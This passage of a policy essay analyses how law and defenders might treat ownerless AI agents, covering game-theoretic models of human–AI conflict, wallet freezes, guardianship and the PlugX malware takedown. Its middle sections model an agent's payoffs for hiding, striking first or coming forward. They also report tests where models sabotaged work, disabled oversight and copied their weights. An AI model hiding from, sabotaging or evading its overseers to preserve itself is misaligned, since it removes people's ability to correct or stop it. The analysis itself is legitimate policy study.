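The only penalty a hostile default imposes on an owner is the loss of the agent. The rule couldn't have prevented the accountant's death, but it might have prompted her to tell her daughter about the newsletter. An owner who has lost interest in an agent loses nothing if a defender deletes it, so the default gives her no reason to switch it off first, though a fine for abandonment would.

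People who release agents on purpose usually care whether the agents survive. The people Ball met who plan to release swarms might give up if they expected defenders to delete the swarms within days. Or they might seal the keys, start with more copies and spread them over more hosts. The default could therefore lead to fewer releases but make the remaining agents harder to stop. Nobody has evidence about which effect would be larger.

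### The tax advantage of disowning an agent

Tyler Cowen argues in Advisor Perspectives' *The Taxman Will Eventually Come for AI Too* (2023) that some owners could profit from giving up ownership of an agent. Because agents can create other agents, he expects that much AI income will have no human or corporate owner to tax. If governments left these agents untaxed, their labour would undercut taxed human labour, and people would release too many of them. A person could program an agent to do what she wants, renounce ownership and go on using its services tax-free.

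Fagan describes a more deceptive version, in which the owner cuts every visible link to the agent but secretly programs it to keep working for her. If it causes an accident, it looks like an independent contractor outside her control. It also collects payments from customers and secretly passes them on to her. She is still its principal, and this is ordinary tax evasion.

Suppose the accountant had done this with the newsletter, which makes $1,800 a year in profit. If she pays 30% tax, she keeps $1,260. If she disowns the agent and takes the profits in secret, she keeps all $1,800 unless a defender destroys the agent. Assuming she would then lose the whole year's profit, she makes more on average by disowning the agent if the yearly chance of destruction is below 30%, the same as the tax rate.

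Strict enforcement of a hostile default could therefore cancel the tax advantage. But if the owner can start another newsletter within a few weeks, she loses much less than a year's profit. Destroying the agent also never costs her more than it was worth to her, whereas a tax authority that traced the payments could demand the unpaid tax plus penalties. The threat of losing the agent is an even weaker deterrent for someone whose cheap agent does a million dollars of damage.

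In Michigan Law's *Regulating Autonomous AI Through Taxation*, the tax scholar Reuven Avi-Yonah proposes taxing the agent itself. The government or an independent non-profit would score each agent for the harm it causes, and the score would affect its tax rate. An agent directed to maximise its bank balance would then have a reason to avoid causing harm. Owners would also save less tax by disowning an agent, because the agent would still owe some.

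A hostile default is like a 100% tax on every ownerless agent, so an agent gains nothing by behaving well. Avi-Yonah's proposal has a weakness too, because somebody has to see the agent's income and measure its harm, and a clever agent might learn to conceal both.

### Registering, hiding and renting a name

For most owners, registering would be the easiest response. If an agent is worth $500 to its owner and the default creates a 20% chance of losing it, she should be willing to spend up to $100 on registration. The founders of GreatFire, who hide from the Chinese authorities, would be far more reluctant to give their names. They would probably accept the risk of losing some software, or look for someone else to register it.

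A hostile default would create demand for sham owners. Broughel's *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents* discusses an August 2026 essay by Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson about "untethered" agents, whose actions nobody can usefully trace to a legally accountable person or institution. By this definition, an agent nominally owned by a shell company can be untethered, because there is no real defendant to sue.

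A default that used this definition would give people less reason to rent a name. However, a defensive system can check within a second whether an agent has a registered owner, but not whether a court could make that owner pay. If defenders rely on the quick check, owners who want to hide only need to pass that one.

### Salib and Goldstein's game

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue that people would be safer if the law gave some AIs rights. They consider future AIs that have roughly human ability, have goals that conflict with ours, and can anticipate what we will do. These AIs are "moderately powerful", meaning they could resist human control but could not be sure of winning a fight. Under current law they would be property, with no rights or duties of their own.

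The game has two players, humans and AIs, and each can attack or ignore the other. Humans can attack by shutting the AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them. An AI attack is anything that might stop humans from pursuing their goals. A side that attacks does so as hard as it can, because an opponent who survives may strike back. Each cell of this table lists the AIs' payoff first and the humans' second.

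| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. So whatever humans do, the AIs do better by attacking, and the same is true for humans. Both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual attack is its only equilibrium, the only outcome in which neither side could do better by changing its own choice.

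Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values. Salib and Goldstein assume that an attacker can gain by seizing resources, that attacking is better than being attacked, and that a war between two attackers destroys the most. They acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game.

Threatening the AIs with punishment doesn't help, because they already expect humans to destroy them if they can. Giving them only a right not to be shut down may not help either. Suppose humans are still allowed to make the AIs work for them, and the two sides divide the 5,000 that humans would have gained from a one-sided attack. The AIs need more than 1,000, or they would rather fight. Humans need more than 3,000, or they would rather leave the AIs alone. A split of 1,500 for the AIs and 3,500 for humans satisfies both. If a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999, no split would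 work. The AIs would also have reason to doubt a promise that leaves humans worse off each time they keep it.

### How contracts are meant to change the game

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make enforceable contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI might, for example, invent a vaccine in return for computing power. Without a court, each side would be tempted to take what the other provides and give nothing back. If a court can make a cheater pay damages, each side gets a payoff of 3 from trading honestly and only 2 from cheating.

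A successful attack earns 5,000, far more than a single trade, but it ends all future trade. After 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, so neither gains by attacking if both expect to trade for that long. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a side that expects to be attacked does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein therefore also see rights as a signal that humans intend to cooperate, one that is more convincing if humans grant the rights before AIs become dangerous.

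This result depends heavily on how long trade is likely to last. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (giving later gains less weight) and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But with discounting, even an unlimited number of trades may not be enough. If each trade has a chance *x* of being the last, the expected total is 3/*x*, which exceeds 5,000 only if *x* is below 0.06%. An agent that trades once a day would have to expect to survive for more than four and a half years. The payoffs are only illustrative, but an agent that any defender may delete on sight could hardly expect to survive that long.

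### A harmless agent that expects destruction

The newsletter agent doesn't fit this game because it is much too weak to overthrow anyone. People also have less reason to attack it. In Salib and Goldstein's account, humans attack first because an AI company wants its computers back for a more obedient model. Nobody owns the newsletter agent, and its host earns $40 a month by leaving it alone. A hostile default would create a conflict that neither side's interests require.

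The agent could also hide, an option the game leaves out. It could imitate a customer's browser, move between hosts and avoid services that ask about ownership. It could instead come forward by telling a registry or court that its owner is gone, or strike first by disabling the systems that search for it.

Suppose the agent would achieve all of its goal by running undisturbed for the next few years, and give that outcome a value of 100. Hiding lowers the value by 10 because the agent loses some customers, and the value falls to 0 if a defender finds it. If the agent strikes first, it has a 15% chance of remaining free to continue and is otherwise destroyed. Without a safe way to come forward, doing so has a value of 0.

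Now suppose a government offers the agent a safe way to come forward. The agent may continue if it accepts supervision and other conditions, which reduce its payoff from 100 to 80. If it believes there is a 90% chance that the government will keep its word, coming forward has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 80, or 72. The table uses these invented figures to show the agent's expected payoffs at two levels of detection.

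| Agent's choice | No safe way, 40% chance of discovery | No safe way, 90% chance | Safe way, 40% chance | Safe way, 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Come forward | 0 | 0 | **72** | **72** |
| Hide | **54** | 9 | 54 | 9 |
| Strike first | 15 | **15** | 15 | 15 |

Without a safe way to come forward, the agent does best by hiding when detection is poor and by striking first when detection is good. Better detection therefore makes a hostile default more dangerous if discovery leads only to destruction. If the agent has a safe way to come forward, better detection helps by lowering the trust it needs to do so. It must be more than 67.5% sure that the government will keep its word when the chance of discovery is 40%, but only about 19% sure when the chance is 90%.

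These figures show which action would benefit an agent most, not what a particular agent would do. A model thoroughly trained against hacking might never consider a strike, even if it offered the best odds. Hiding is the more likely problem, and it would make harmless agents harder to tell from hostile ones. An agent in hiding also can't easily ask a publisher for a licence, so it has fewer lawful ways to get the articles it needs.

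### Whether agents need to value survival

An agent could respond this way without fearing death, because staying in operation is useful for almost any long-term goal. An agent that sends a weekly newsletter, for example, can't send the next issue if somebody deletes it. Salib and Goldstein cite staged tests in which versions of Claude and GPT-4 learned that systems with different goals would replace them. Some introduced subtle mistakes into their work, tried to disable oversight or copied what they took to be their own weights to another server.

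By contrast, the agents that broke into Hugging Face made no attempt to survive a shutdown. But they were working on short exercises, whereas the newsletter has no planned end, so an agent's response may depend on how long its goal lasts. An agent also has to know about the default to be deterred by it, so a simple agent that never learned of it would carry on as before until defenders deleted it.

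### Deterring copies

Threatening an agent is more complicated when it has copies. Salib and Goldstein suggest that if an AI's copies share the same goals and can coordinate, they are best understood as a single actor. Deleting one of twenty such copies would reduce that actor's output by about a twentieth until it made a replacement. To deter the group, a defender would have to threaten something the copies share, such as their wallet or their access to customers.

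In Hyperdimensional, Ball considers a much broader threat, in which one self-sovereign agent's crime gets all such agents on the same model blacklisted. He presents this mainly as a thought experiment and says the real threshold would have to be much higher than one crime. The threat would give AI agents that help develop new models a reason to make their successors behave well. But the newsletter agent could escape the blacklist by changing models, as it has done before, while unrelated agents on the old model were punished.

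Making each agent a legal person wouldn't solve this problem by itself. Fagan points out that such an agent could create untraceable agents to do its work and secretly send it the money, just as a human owner could. Salib and Goldstein would give AIs no right to copy themselves, partly because large numbers of coordinated copies could disrupt the incentives meant to keep the peace.

### Whether either side could keep a promise

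Salib and Goldstein don't think humans and AIs could simply sign a contract not to destroy each other. If one side broke it and won, no court would be left to hear the case. Small promises are easier to enforce. If the newsletter agent agreed to stop copying articles and deposited its $1,200 with a court, the court could pay the publisher from that money if the copying resumed. The court would still have the money even if the agent switched to a model that ignored the agreement.

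The agent would have its own reasons to doubt that coming forward is safe. A government can tell its officials to leave a registered agent alone, but a company's defensive system in another country may still delete it. People may also expect the agent to become more capable and decide to destroy it while they can. Salib and Goldstein compare this to a war that a strong country starts because it fears a rising rival. A few published cases in which agents came forward and kept running would probably reassure other agents more than a general declaration would.

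### Whether protection would reward escape

If only ownerless agents received protection, an owned agent could gain it by escaping. An owner might also release an agent so that it gained protection and she saved on tax. This is a serious objection to giving ownerless agents a safe way to come forward, and it would be strongest if protection did not depend on how an agent lost its owner.

Salib and Goldstein's proposal largely avoids this problem because it would give the same rights to sufficiently capable AIs still held by companies, so those AIs wouldn't have to escape to get them. A narrower scheme for ownerless agents could return escaped agents to owners who want them back, and keep anyone who deliberately releases an agent liable for the harm it does. The newsletter agent could still come forward, since it neither escaped nor was released.

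But returning escaped agents would give them less reason to come forward. An agent that ran away because its owner meant to delete it would gain nothing from an offer to send it back. Lawmakers would have to choose between encouraging such agents to come forward and discouraging others from escaping, because no single rule would do both well.

### Other objections to the game

Even sympathetic critics find a game with two players and two choices too simple. Salib and Goldstein reply that models of war often treat a whole country as one player, and that the first AI of this kind may also act as a single player. That reply doesn't fit a world of many small agents that run on different models. In that world, an attack by one company need not start a war, and an agent that loses its host can look for another, but a promise from a single company gives the agent very little protection.

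Another objection is that AIs could use their rights to grow rich and powerful until they no longer needed to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein accept that this could happen. They would forbid AIs from improving themselves without human oversight, and scale the penalties to the power an AI gained by breaking this rule. They also argue that rights would at worst delay a conflict, because AIs without rights would attack anyway. This argument is weak for ownerless agents like the newsletter, because it is far from certain that they would come into conflict with humans.

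Trade also prevents conflict only while humans have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She saves money by paying an accountant $300 to do them, even though the accountant takes twice as long. An AI far better than us at everything might similarly hire people to maintain its computers. But if it lacked energy, which people also need, it might prefer to take the energy for itself. The newsletter agent is far from this point because it depends on its subscribers for money.

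### Effects that don't depend on agents' choices

A hostile default could leave mostly hidden agents even if no agent changed its behaviour. Suppose that of 100 ownerless agents, 50 openly say they have no owner and 50 happen to be hard to identify. If defenders delete 80% of the open agents and 20% of the hidden ones each year, 2 open agents and 32 hidden ones remain after two years. A defender who studied the survivors might conclude that ownerless agents are naturally secretive, even though the deletions produced the pattern.

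People would also respond to a hostile default, whatever the agents did. A developer who expected defenders to destroy her agent after her death could program it to hide. Owners would weigh the drawbacks of registering an agent, or the tax saved by disowning it, against the risk of losing it. These effects require only that people care about their money, their privacy or what they have built.

A hostile default would also give people who find an ownerless agent a reason not to report it. If the accountant's daughter discovered the newsletter and reported it, a defender could delete it before she had proved that it was hers. The hosting company might worry that a report would bring an attack on its own server. These reasons would remain even if the agent had begun to copy the publisher's articles and both of them wanted it to stop.

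## Responses short of treating the agent as hostile

The accountant's daughter and the hosting company would have less reason to keep quiet about the newsletter agent if reporting it led to something milder than deletion. Companies, courts and police already use milder measures against people and ordinary software, and legal scholars have proposed others for agents. Having several may be useful. Leibo and colleagues cite the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who found that communities were more likely to manage shared resources well if they could choose between penalties of different severity. The communities she studied included farmers who shared irrigation systems and had neighbours to answer to, so the finding may not apply to software.

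### Refusing service

A website, bank or cloud company can usually turn an agent away without going to court, because it controls its own systems and can choose its customers. The publisher could cancel the leaked password and block the newsletter agent's server within minutes. It could also refuse only part of its service, for instance by letting the agent read public pages slowly but not log in. Most agents without a verified identifier seem to be doing ordinary work, so a partial refusal would mistakenly inconvenience far fewer people than a full block would.

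Qu and colleagues suggest measures that don't require identifying a particular agent. Cloud companies could watch for programs that rent computing in unusual patterns, and services could make fully automated transactions more expensive. A small charge for each new account would barely affect the newsletter agent but would be costly for an agent that opens thousands of accounts to send spam. They also suggest checks that a human is present, though these are weaker because an agent can hire someone to pass them.

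The companies that provide AI models are probably in the best position to refuse service to an agent with no accountable human behind it. Leibo and colleagues propose that these companies demand valid credentials and check a list of sanctioned agents before answering a request. Only a few companies train the leading models, so the agent could lose access to all of those models if these companies refused. It could still run a downloadable open model, but its work might then be too poor to cover its costs.

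A refusal protects only the company that refuses, and the newsletter agent could move to another publisher's archive. If every host and model provider refuses, the agent stops running, even though nobody decided to destroy it. Companies that share blocklists should therefore record why each agent is on the list. If an agent is listed for using a stolen password, somebody can check the claim and the entry can expire after a year of good behaviour, but an entry for having no owner would probably be permanent.

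### Freezing the agent's money

Qu and colleagues propose that the law attach enforceable duties to an agent's assets. A court that ordered the newsletter agent to pay the publisher $900 could not threaten anyone with prison, but the agent has $1,200 in its wallet, enough to pay. The blockchain's rules let nobody disable the wallet itself. But a stablecoin's issuer can often blacklist an address, which stops the stablecoins there from moving, and an exchange can lock coins it holds for a customer. No issuer or exchange can freeze bitcoin that the agent controls with its own key.

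American officials can sometimes get tokens frozen without a judge by asking the issuer, according to Mondaq's *The Legal Risks And Practical Considerations Of Digital Asset Blacklisting*. It also explains that a federal law, the GENIUS Act, requires stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze or destroy tokens. The issuer generally doesn't know the reason for the request, so a holder who objects has to persuade the agency with records of how she got the money. This account comes from lawyers who represent such holders and mostly see the cases that go wrong. Still, an orphaned agent like the newsletter agent would be worse off than their clients, because it might have a record of every subscription but nobody to present it.

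In England and Wales, police and some other agencies can ask a magistrates' court to freeze a crypto wallet if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that its contents come from crime. The first publicised use of this power, in July 2025, froze just over £11,000 in the investigation of a company that had reportedly collapsed about £280 million in debt. The power covers only wallets run by a provider with a UK connection (Barnard, 2025, *Crypto-wallet freezing orders*). It would not reach an agent that keeps its own key.

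Freezing can work on a much larger scale when companies cooperate. Hackers stole an estimated $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. The Korea Times' *US obtains court approval to seize, restrain over $1.2 bil. stolen* (2026) reports that about two weeks later, American authorities and private companies had frozen more than $2.7 billion, roughly 43% of it. The FBI blames North Korean hackers, who are experienced at laundering money, so an ordinary agent might find it harder to keep moving its funds.

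Courts can also make these orders without knowing whom they are acting against. ITWeb's *Binance secures order to freeze stolen $6.5bn crypto* describes an order from a court in Abu Dhabi against unidentified people. Binance's lawyers may serve it through blockchains, and exchanges receive a constantly updated list of 26,000 wallet addresses. Protos' *Binance uses crypto dust to freeze $6.5B in stolen bitcoin* (2026) reports that the lawyers sent notice with tiny payments to the wallets. The order doesn't itself stop coins from moving, so it depends on exchanges and issuers obeying it. But this way of giving notice could be useful with an ownerless agent, because an agent that monitors its wallet could read the message and stop doing what the court objected to.

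An English judge took a similar approach in *Smithers v Persons Unknown* (2026), a cryptocurrency fraud case. Mondaq's *Commercial Court Finds Good Arguable Case* reports that he continued a freeze because the victims had a good arguable case, the money might otherwise disappear, and the loss had a sufficient link to England. The allegations were also detailed, plausible and unanswered. Allegations against an orphaned agent will often go unanswered, so a court should give silence less weight there than it would with a suspected fraudster. A court might also need new legislation before it could make such an order against an agent with no person behind it, known or unknown.

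Freezing the newsletter agent's money need not shut it down. English freezing orders normally let a defendant pay living costs and ordinary business expenses. A court could likewise freeze the agent's savings but let it spend $250 a month to keep running while somebody investigates. An issuer's blacklist can't make this exception because it blocks every payment from the address.

### Arresting an agent like a ship

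Maritime law lets a creditor who can't reach a ship's owner sue the ship itself. The authorities detain the ship, and if the owner doesn't come to court and settle the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo. Leibo and colleagues suggest a similar procedure for agents whose owners are absent. For the newsletter agent, it might go like this:

1. The publisher files a claim for the copied articles and shows the court its login records.
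2. A judge orders the hosting company to suspend the agent and keep a complete copy, including the key to its wallet.
3. The court publishes a notice, writes to the accountant's last known address and sets a deadline.
4. If the daughter comes forward, she can contest the claim, or deposit money with the court so that the agent can run in the meantime.
5. If nobody comes forward, the court decides the claim on the evidence. It can pay the publisher from the wallet or sell the agent.

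The court's authority to detain the agent comes from the publisher's claim. The owner's absence only explains why the publisher is suing the agent instead of a person. A court would therefore have had no reason to arrest the newsletter agent during the two years when it did nothing wrong.

Lawmakers would have to create this procedure, since the existing rules are for ships and their cargo. It would also work badly against an agent with copies because, unlike a ship, the agent may already be running on another server when the order arrives. If agents needed registration to trade, a court could seize the registration instead, as Leibo and colleagues suggest, but registries would have to record which agent created which to stop copies from registering as new agents.

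Arresting the machine an agent runs on achieves less if the keys to the agent's money are sealed inside a chip, because the court could keep the machine switched off but couldn't spend the money. Even without sealed keys, a sale might raise little. A newsletter that earns $150 a month, for example, is worth very little if its subscribers leave during the case.

### Giving the agent a new owner

Fagan would use property law to give an untraceable agent an owner who can pay its taxes and answer for the harm it does. If the agent is on machines that only one person or company uses, that party would take control of it. Fagan compares this to the law on beavers, under which they often belong to the owner of the land where they build their homes. For example, an employee might build an agent on his firm's server and leave, and the agent might then create another that nobody can trace. The firm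 would own the new agent and could switch off the server or remove its drives if the agent caused trouble.

Under Fagan's rule for the cloud, which follows the law on wild animals that roam freely, the first person to gain access to a stray agent becomes its owner. He argues that a company like Amazon has no more incentive than anyone else to improve a stray agent on its servers, whereas a new owner could improve it or sell it to somebody with a better use for it. If capturing an agent costs more than it is worth, a government or charity could pay a bounty. Bounties could also cover malicious agents that are hard to find.

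Fagan rejects automatic government ownership because a government that declared itself the owner would still have to capture the agent to control it, and would have less reason to hurry without rivals. He would let officials compete with everyone else to capture the agent, and nobody would collect the bounty if the officials got it first.

Unlike a freeze or a refusal, this approach can restore an accountable principal. But in the cloud it rewards people for breaking into a hosting company's servers. Fagan acknowledges that hacking laws and cloud contracts now prohibit this and would have to change. Changing them would be risky, because anyone who wanted to capture an agent would have an incentive to conclude that it has no traceable owner. A rival could take the newsletter's savings and subscriber list while the accountant's daughter was still sorting through her mother's papers. Someone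 could seize GreatFire's software in the same way.

Fagan's own discussion of lost property suggests a safer rule. If a customer leaves her wallet in a restaurant, the restaurant looks after it and may eventually keep it if she doesn't return. Fagan thinks an untraceable agent is more like a banknote dropped on the floor, which the finder keeps because the owner can't retrace her steps to it. But a hosting company is in much the same position as the restaurant, since it has the customer's account records and can suspend the agent without breaking into anything. It could hold the agent for a year while it looked for the owner or her heirs, and a court could then sell the agent. Any bounty could go to the person who reported the agent to the host.

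Bounties can also increase the supply of whatever they are meant to remove. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi paid people for rats' tails, and some residents began to breed rats. A bounty on ownerless agents would give people a reason to release them, unless the bounty were less than the cost of making an agent.

### Appointing a guardian

A court could instead appoint a guardian to look after an agent without owning it. Leibo and colleagues point to New Zealand's Whanganui River, which has human guardians and became a legal person in 2017 without being declared conscious.

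The newsletter's host or one of its subscribers might ask the court to appoint a guardian for the agent. The guardian would receive the wallet key, could correct or stop the agent, and would have to search for heirs. A guardian who read an occasional issue might have noticed the copied articles. If the court also made the guardian responsible for any harm the agent caused, the agent would have an accountable principal again.

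The main obstacle to appointing a guardian is money. A guardian who charged $100 an hour and worked one hour a month would take two-thirds of the newsletter's surplus, and few people would accept liability for a stranger's software at that price. A public office could look after many small agents more cheaply. In England and Wales, the Public Trustee formally holds the property of someone who dies without a will until a court appoints an administrator. A similar office could hold agents with no accountable human and wind down those that nobody wanted.

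A guardian whose duty is to the agent may also want to keep it running when other people would be safer without it. A court would therefore have to spell out her duties to those people, including when she must switch the agent off. She could do little for an agent built so that nobody can change its instructions.

### Holding the agent itself liable

Lawmakers could also give an agent a limited legal personality, without the rights of a human being. As Qu and colleagues describe it, a court could then fine the agent, order it to stop an activity, or require it to carry insurance or post a bond.

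The main objection to making the agent itself liable is that this would shield the people responsible. Suppose a developer puts $5,000 into an agent that later does $100,000 of damage. If only the agent is liable, its victims can recover at most whatever it still holds, and the developer keeps any profits it has already sent her.

Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists at the Vatican on 30 October 2026 that granting AI systems rights or legal personhood risked obscuring human responsibility and "leaving those who suffer harm to confront a faceless entity", according to Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*. Associated Press' *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race* reports that he also called for independent oversight and remedies for any harm AI causes.

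This objection is persuasive when a developer or someone who profits is still around. Qu and colleagues largely accept it and would keep such people liable too, especially if they had left out required safeguards. The agent's own liability would only add another source of compensation.

The objection is weaker for orphaned agents. The accountant is dead, so the publisher already has no living owner to sue, and letting it claim the $1,200 in the wallet would not let anyone escape liability. But the rule would be hard to limit to genuine orphans, because an owner could make her agent look like one. Keeping anyone who profits from the agent liable would remove much of the temptation, if investigators can trace the payments. The agent would also need insurance or a deposit from the start, since legal personality doesn't give it any money.

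### The PlugX worm

The closest precedent for action against abandoned code involves PlugX, malware that hackers use to control Windows computers and steal files. It is far simpler than an AI agent. One version spreads through USB drives, and each infected computer contacts a fixed internet address for instructions. By September 2023 the hackers had stopped using one of these addresses, and the French security company Sekoia took it over for $7.

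Aimé and Meslay (2024) report in *Unplugging PlugX* that their team at Sekoia saw more than 2.5 million IP addresses in over 170 countries contact the server over six months, with 90,000 to 100,000 on a typical day. The daily figure is a better guide to the number of infected computers, because one computer may use many addresses over six months.

The PlugX malware was still dangerous after its makers had abandoned it. The hackers had lost control of the infected computers, but Sekoia warned that anyone who took over the server could send those computers new commands, according to SecurityWeek. An orphaned agent that took instructions from an expired web address could be taken over in a similar way, which is a good reason to find it a custodian early.

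Sekoia found that it could make the PlugX malware delete itself by sending a command already built into it. It could also send new code to clean infected USB drives, but this would have changed files belonging to strangers. Sekoia offered national authorities the means to carry out the removal. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, 34 countries asked for data on infected networks, 22 expressed interest in removing the malware, and operations went ahead in ten. The campaign relied mainly on the self-delete command, which was less intrusive, and sent 59,475 removal messages to 5,539 IP addresses.

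In the United States, the FBI asked a court for permission. The Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* relies on a law against damaging computers without authorisation and a rule that lets one judge authorise remote searches when the damaged computers are in five or more judicial districts. The FBI had tested the command and found that it didn't affect legitimate files. Each warrant was to last 14 days. The FBI asked to delay notifying the computers' owners until January 2025 so that the hackers wouldn't learn of the operation and change the malware. It planned to notify the owners through their internet providers.

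Officials announced the PlugX operation in January 2025, months after the deletions had begun. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* says that the court issued the first of nine warrants in August 2024 and that the last expired on 3 January 2025. The FBI removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks. At least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but the number of addresses can differ from the number of computers, so we can't tell from these figures what share of infections the FBI removed. An infected USB drive could also reinfect a cleaned computer.

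PlugX was malicious by design, so the FBI didn't have to ask whether a particular copy had a legitimate use. Nobody depended on it, and one set of tests could cover thousands of copies. Officials still sought court approval nine times and limited what they deleted. The newsletter agent, by contrast, has paying subscribers, can change its behaviour and has no tested command that safely removes it.

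The FBI also attributed the PlugX malware to a hacking group that it says the Chinese government paid. The operation is therefore a precedent for removing harmful code under court supervision when its makers are known but out of reach. The warrants were based on the damage PlugX did, not on the lack of a responsible owner.

### Choosing a response

The earlier formula for deciding whether to delete an agent also works for milder responses. With *C* for the cost of a mistaken action and *L* for the loss averted, a defender should act if the chance *p* that the agent is hostile satisfies:

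p > C / (C + L)

Suppose that 5% of the agents a company examines are hostile, and that hostile agents are four times as likely as harmless ones to have no owner. Learning that an agent has no owner then raises the odds that it is hostile from 5:95 to 20:95, a probability of about 17%. If the company also sees harmful conduct that is ten times as common among hostile agents, and treats it as independent evidence, the odds rise to 200:95, or about 68%.

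As an example with invented figures, let *L* be 20. The threshold is then about 5% for refusing service (*C* = 1), 13% for suspension (*C* = 3), and 33% for destruction (*C* = 10).

| What the company knows | Chance that the agent is hostile | Refuse service? | Suspend? | Destroy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 5% | Yes, barely | No | No |
| It has no owner | 17% | Yes | Yes | No |
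| It has behaved harmfully | 34% | Yes | Yes | Yes, barely |
| Both | 68% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In this example, the missing owner is enough to justify suspending the agent but not destroying it. The company could refuse service to any agent it examined, whether or not the agent had an owner. Harmful conduct seen by the company would justify destroying the agent even if it had an owner, though the lack of one makes the case less borderline.

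The answers depend on how much loss each response averts. If the company refuses service, the agent can still attack others, so refusing might avert a loss of only 4 instead of 20. The threshold for refusing would then be 20%, and the agent's lack of an owner would not be enough to justify it.

A response can also pass this test and still be worse than a milder one. Suppose suspension averts only 18 of the 20, because a suspended agent might be restarted. Destroying the agent would avert 2 more but add 7 to the loss from a mistake, so it is better than suspension only if *p* is above 7/9, or about 78%. At 68%, the company should suspend the agent and keep looking for evidence.

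The two pieces of evidence may not be independent either. Suppose an agent disguises its traffic as an ordinary customer's. Harmless ownerless agents may do this more often than harmless owned ones, because websites turn ownerless agents away when they are open about what they are. If the disguise is then only three times as common among hostile ownerless agents as among harmless ownerless ones, *p* is about 39% instead of 68%. Conduct such as stealing passwords is better evidence, since harmless agents have little reason to do it whether or not they have owners.

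### Acting in an emergency

Courts can move quickly when they have to. In the PlugX case, the FBI agent swore a statement to the judge by telephone. But an AI agent might do most of its damage within an hour. A defender deciding whether to wait should include in *L* only the loss expected before a court or owner could act, since the court or owner can deal with the rest.

Suppose an agent is draining bank accounts at $10,000 an hour and a judge could rule within six hours. Waiting could cost $60,000. If suspending the agent by mistake would cost $500, suspension is worthwhile when the chance that the agent is hostile is above 0.8%. The newsletter agent's copying might cost the publisher $50 a day, or $100 over the two days its host might take to answer a complaint. If breaking into the server risked $2,000 of damage to other customers, the publisher would have to be more than 95% sure that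 the break-in was justified. It would do better to block the agent and wait for the host.

An emergency doesn't give a company authority over other people's machines. If neither the host nor a network operator will stop the agent, the police can ask for an urgent warrant. Some legal systems excuse damage done to prevent a greater harm, but a company that relied on this would find out only afterwards whether a court agreed.

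A defensive AI may have to act before anyone can supervise it, so its operators should decide beforehand what it may do alone. Blocking an agent, saving evidence and asking its host to suspend it are fairly easy to reverse, but a person should normally decide whether to delete it. A possible exception is an agent that spreads through stolen computers faster than hosts can suspend it. Even then, officials could seek a warrant in advance for a tested removal method and keep one copy of the agent as evidence.

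The review after an emergency suspension could follow the practice for freezing orders. An English court can grant a first order without hearing the other side, but the claimant must soon return and justify keeping it. The suspension could end after 72 hours unless the defender persuaded an independent reviewer to extend it. The defender should have to prove its case, because there may be nobody to argue for the agent. The reviewer could appoint a lawyer to represent an absent owner's interests, and ask the host and users what they know.

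The reviewer should look mainly at what the agent did, because an orphaned agent would always lose if the test were whether an owner had come forward. If the defender was wrong to stop the agent, it should restart it from the saved copy and pay for the losses, much as a navy must compensate a ship it had no good reason to board. If the defender was right, a court could assign the agent a new owner, appoint a guardian or order its deletion.

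Extensions should also be short. The newsletter's subscribers would start to cancel after a few missed issues, so a suspension of several months could put the newsletter out of business even if the agent had done nothing wrong. The PlugX warrants are a useful model because the FBI had to reapply for each additional 14 days, and its ninth application reported how the removals were going.

Reviewers could publish how many suspended agents turned out to be hostile, and how many in each group, hostile and harmless, had owners. Defenders could then begin to replace the invented 5% and the ratio of 4 with measured figures. Those figures would cover only agents that somebody had already suspected, so they would probably overstate the danger from ownerless agents in general.
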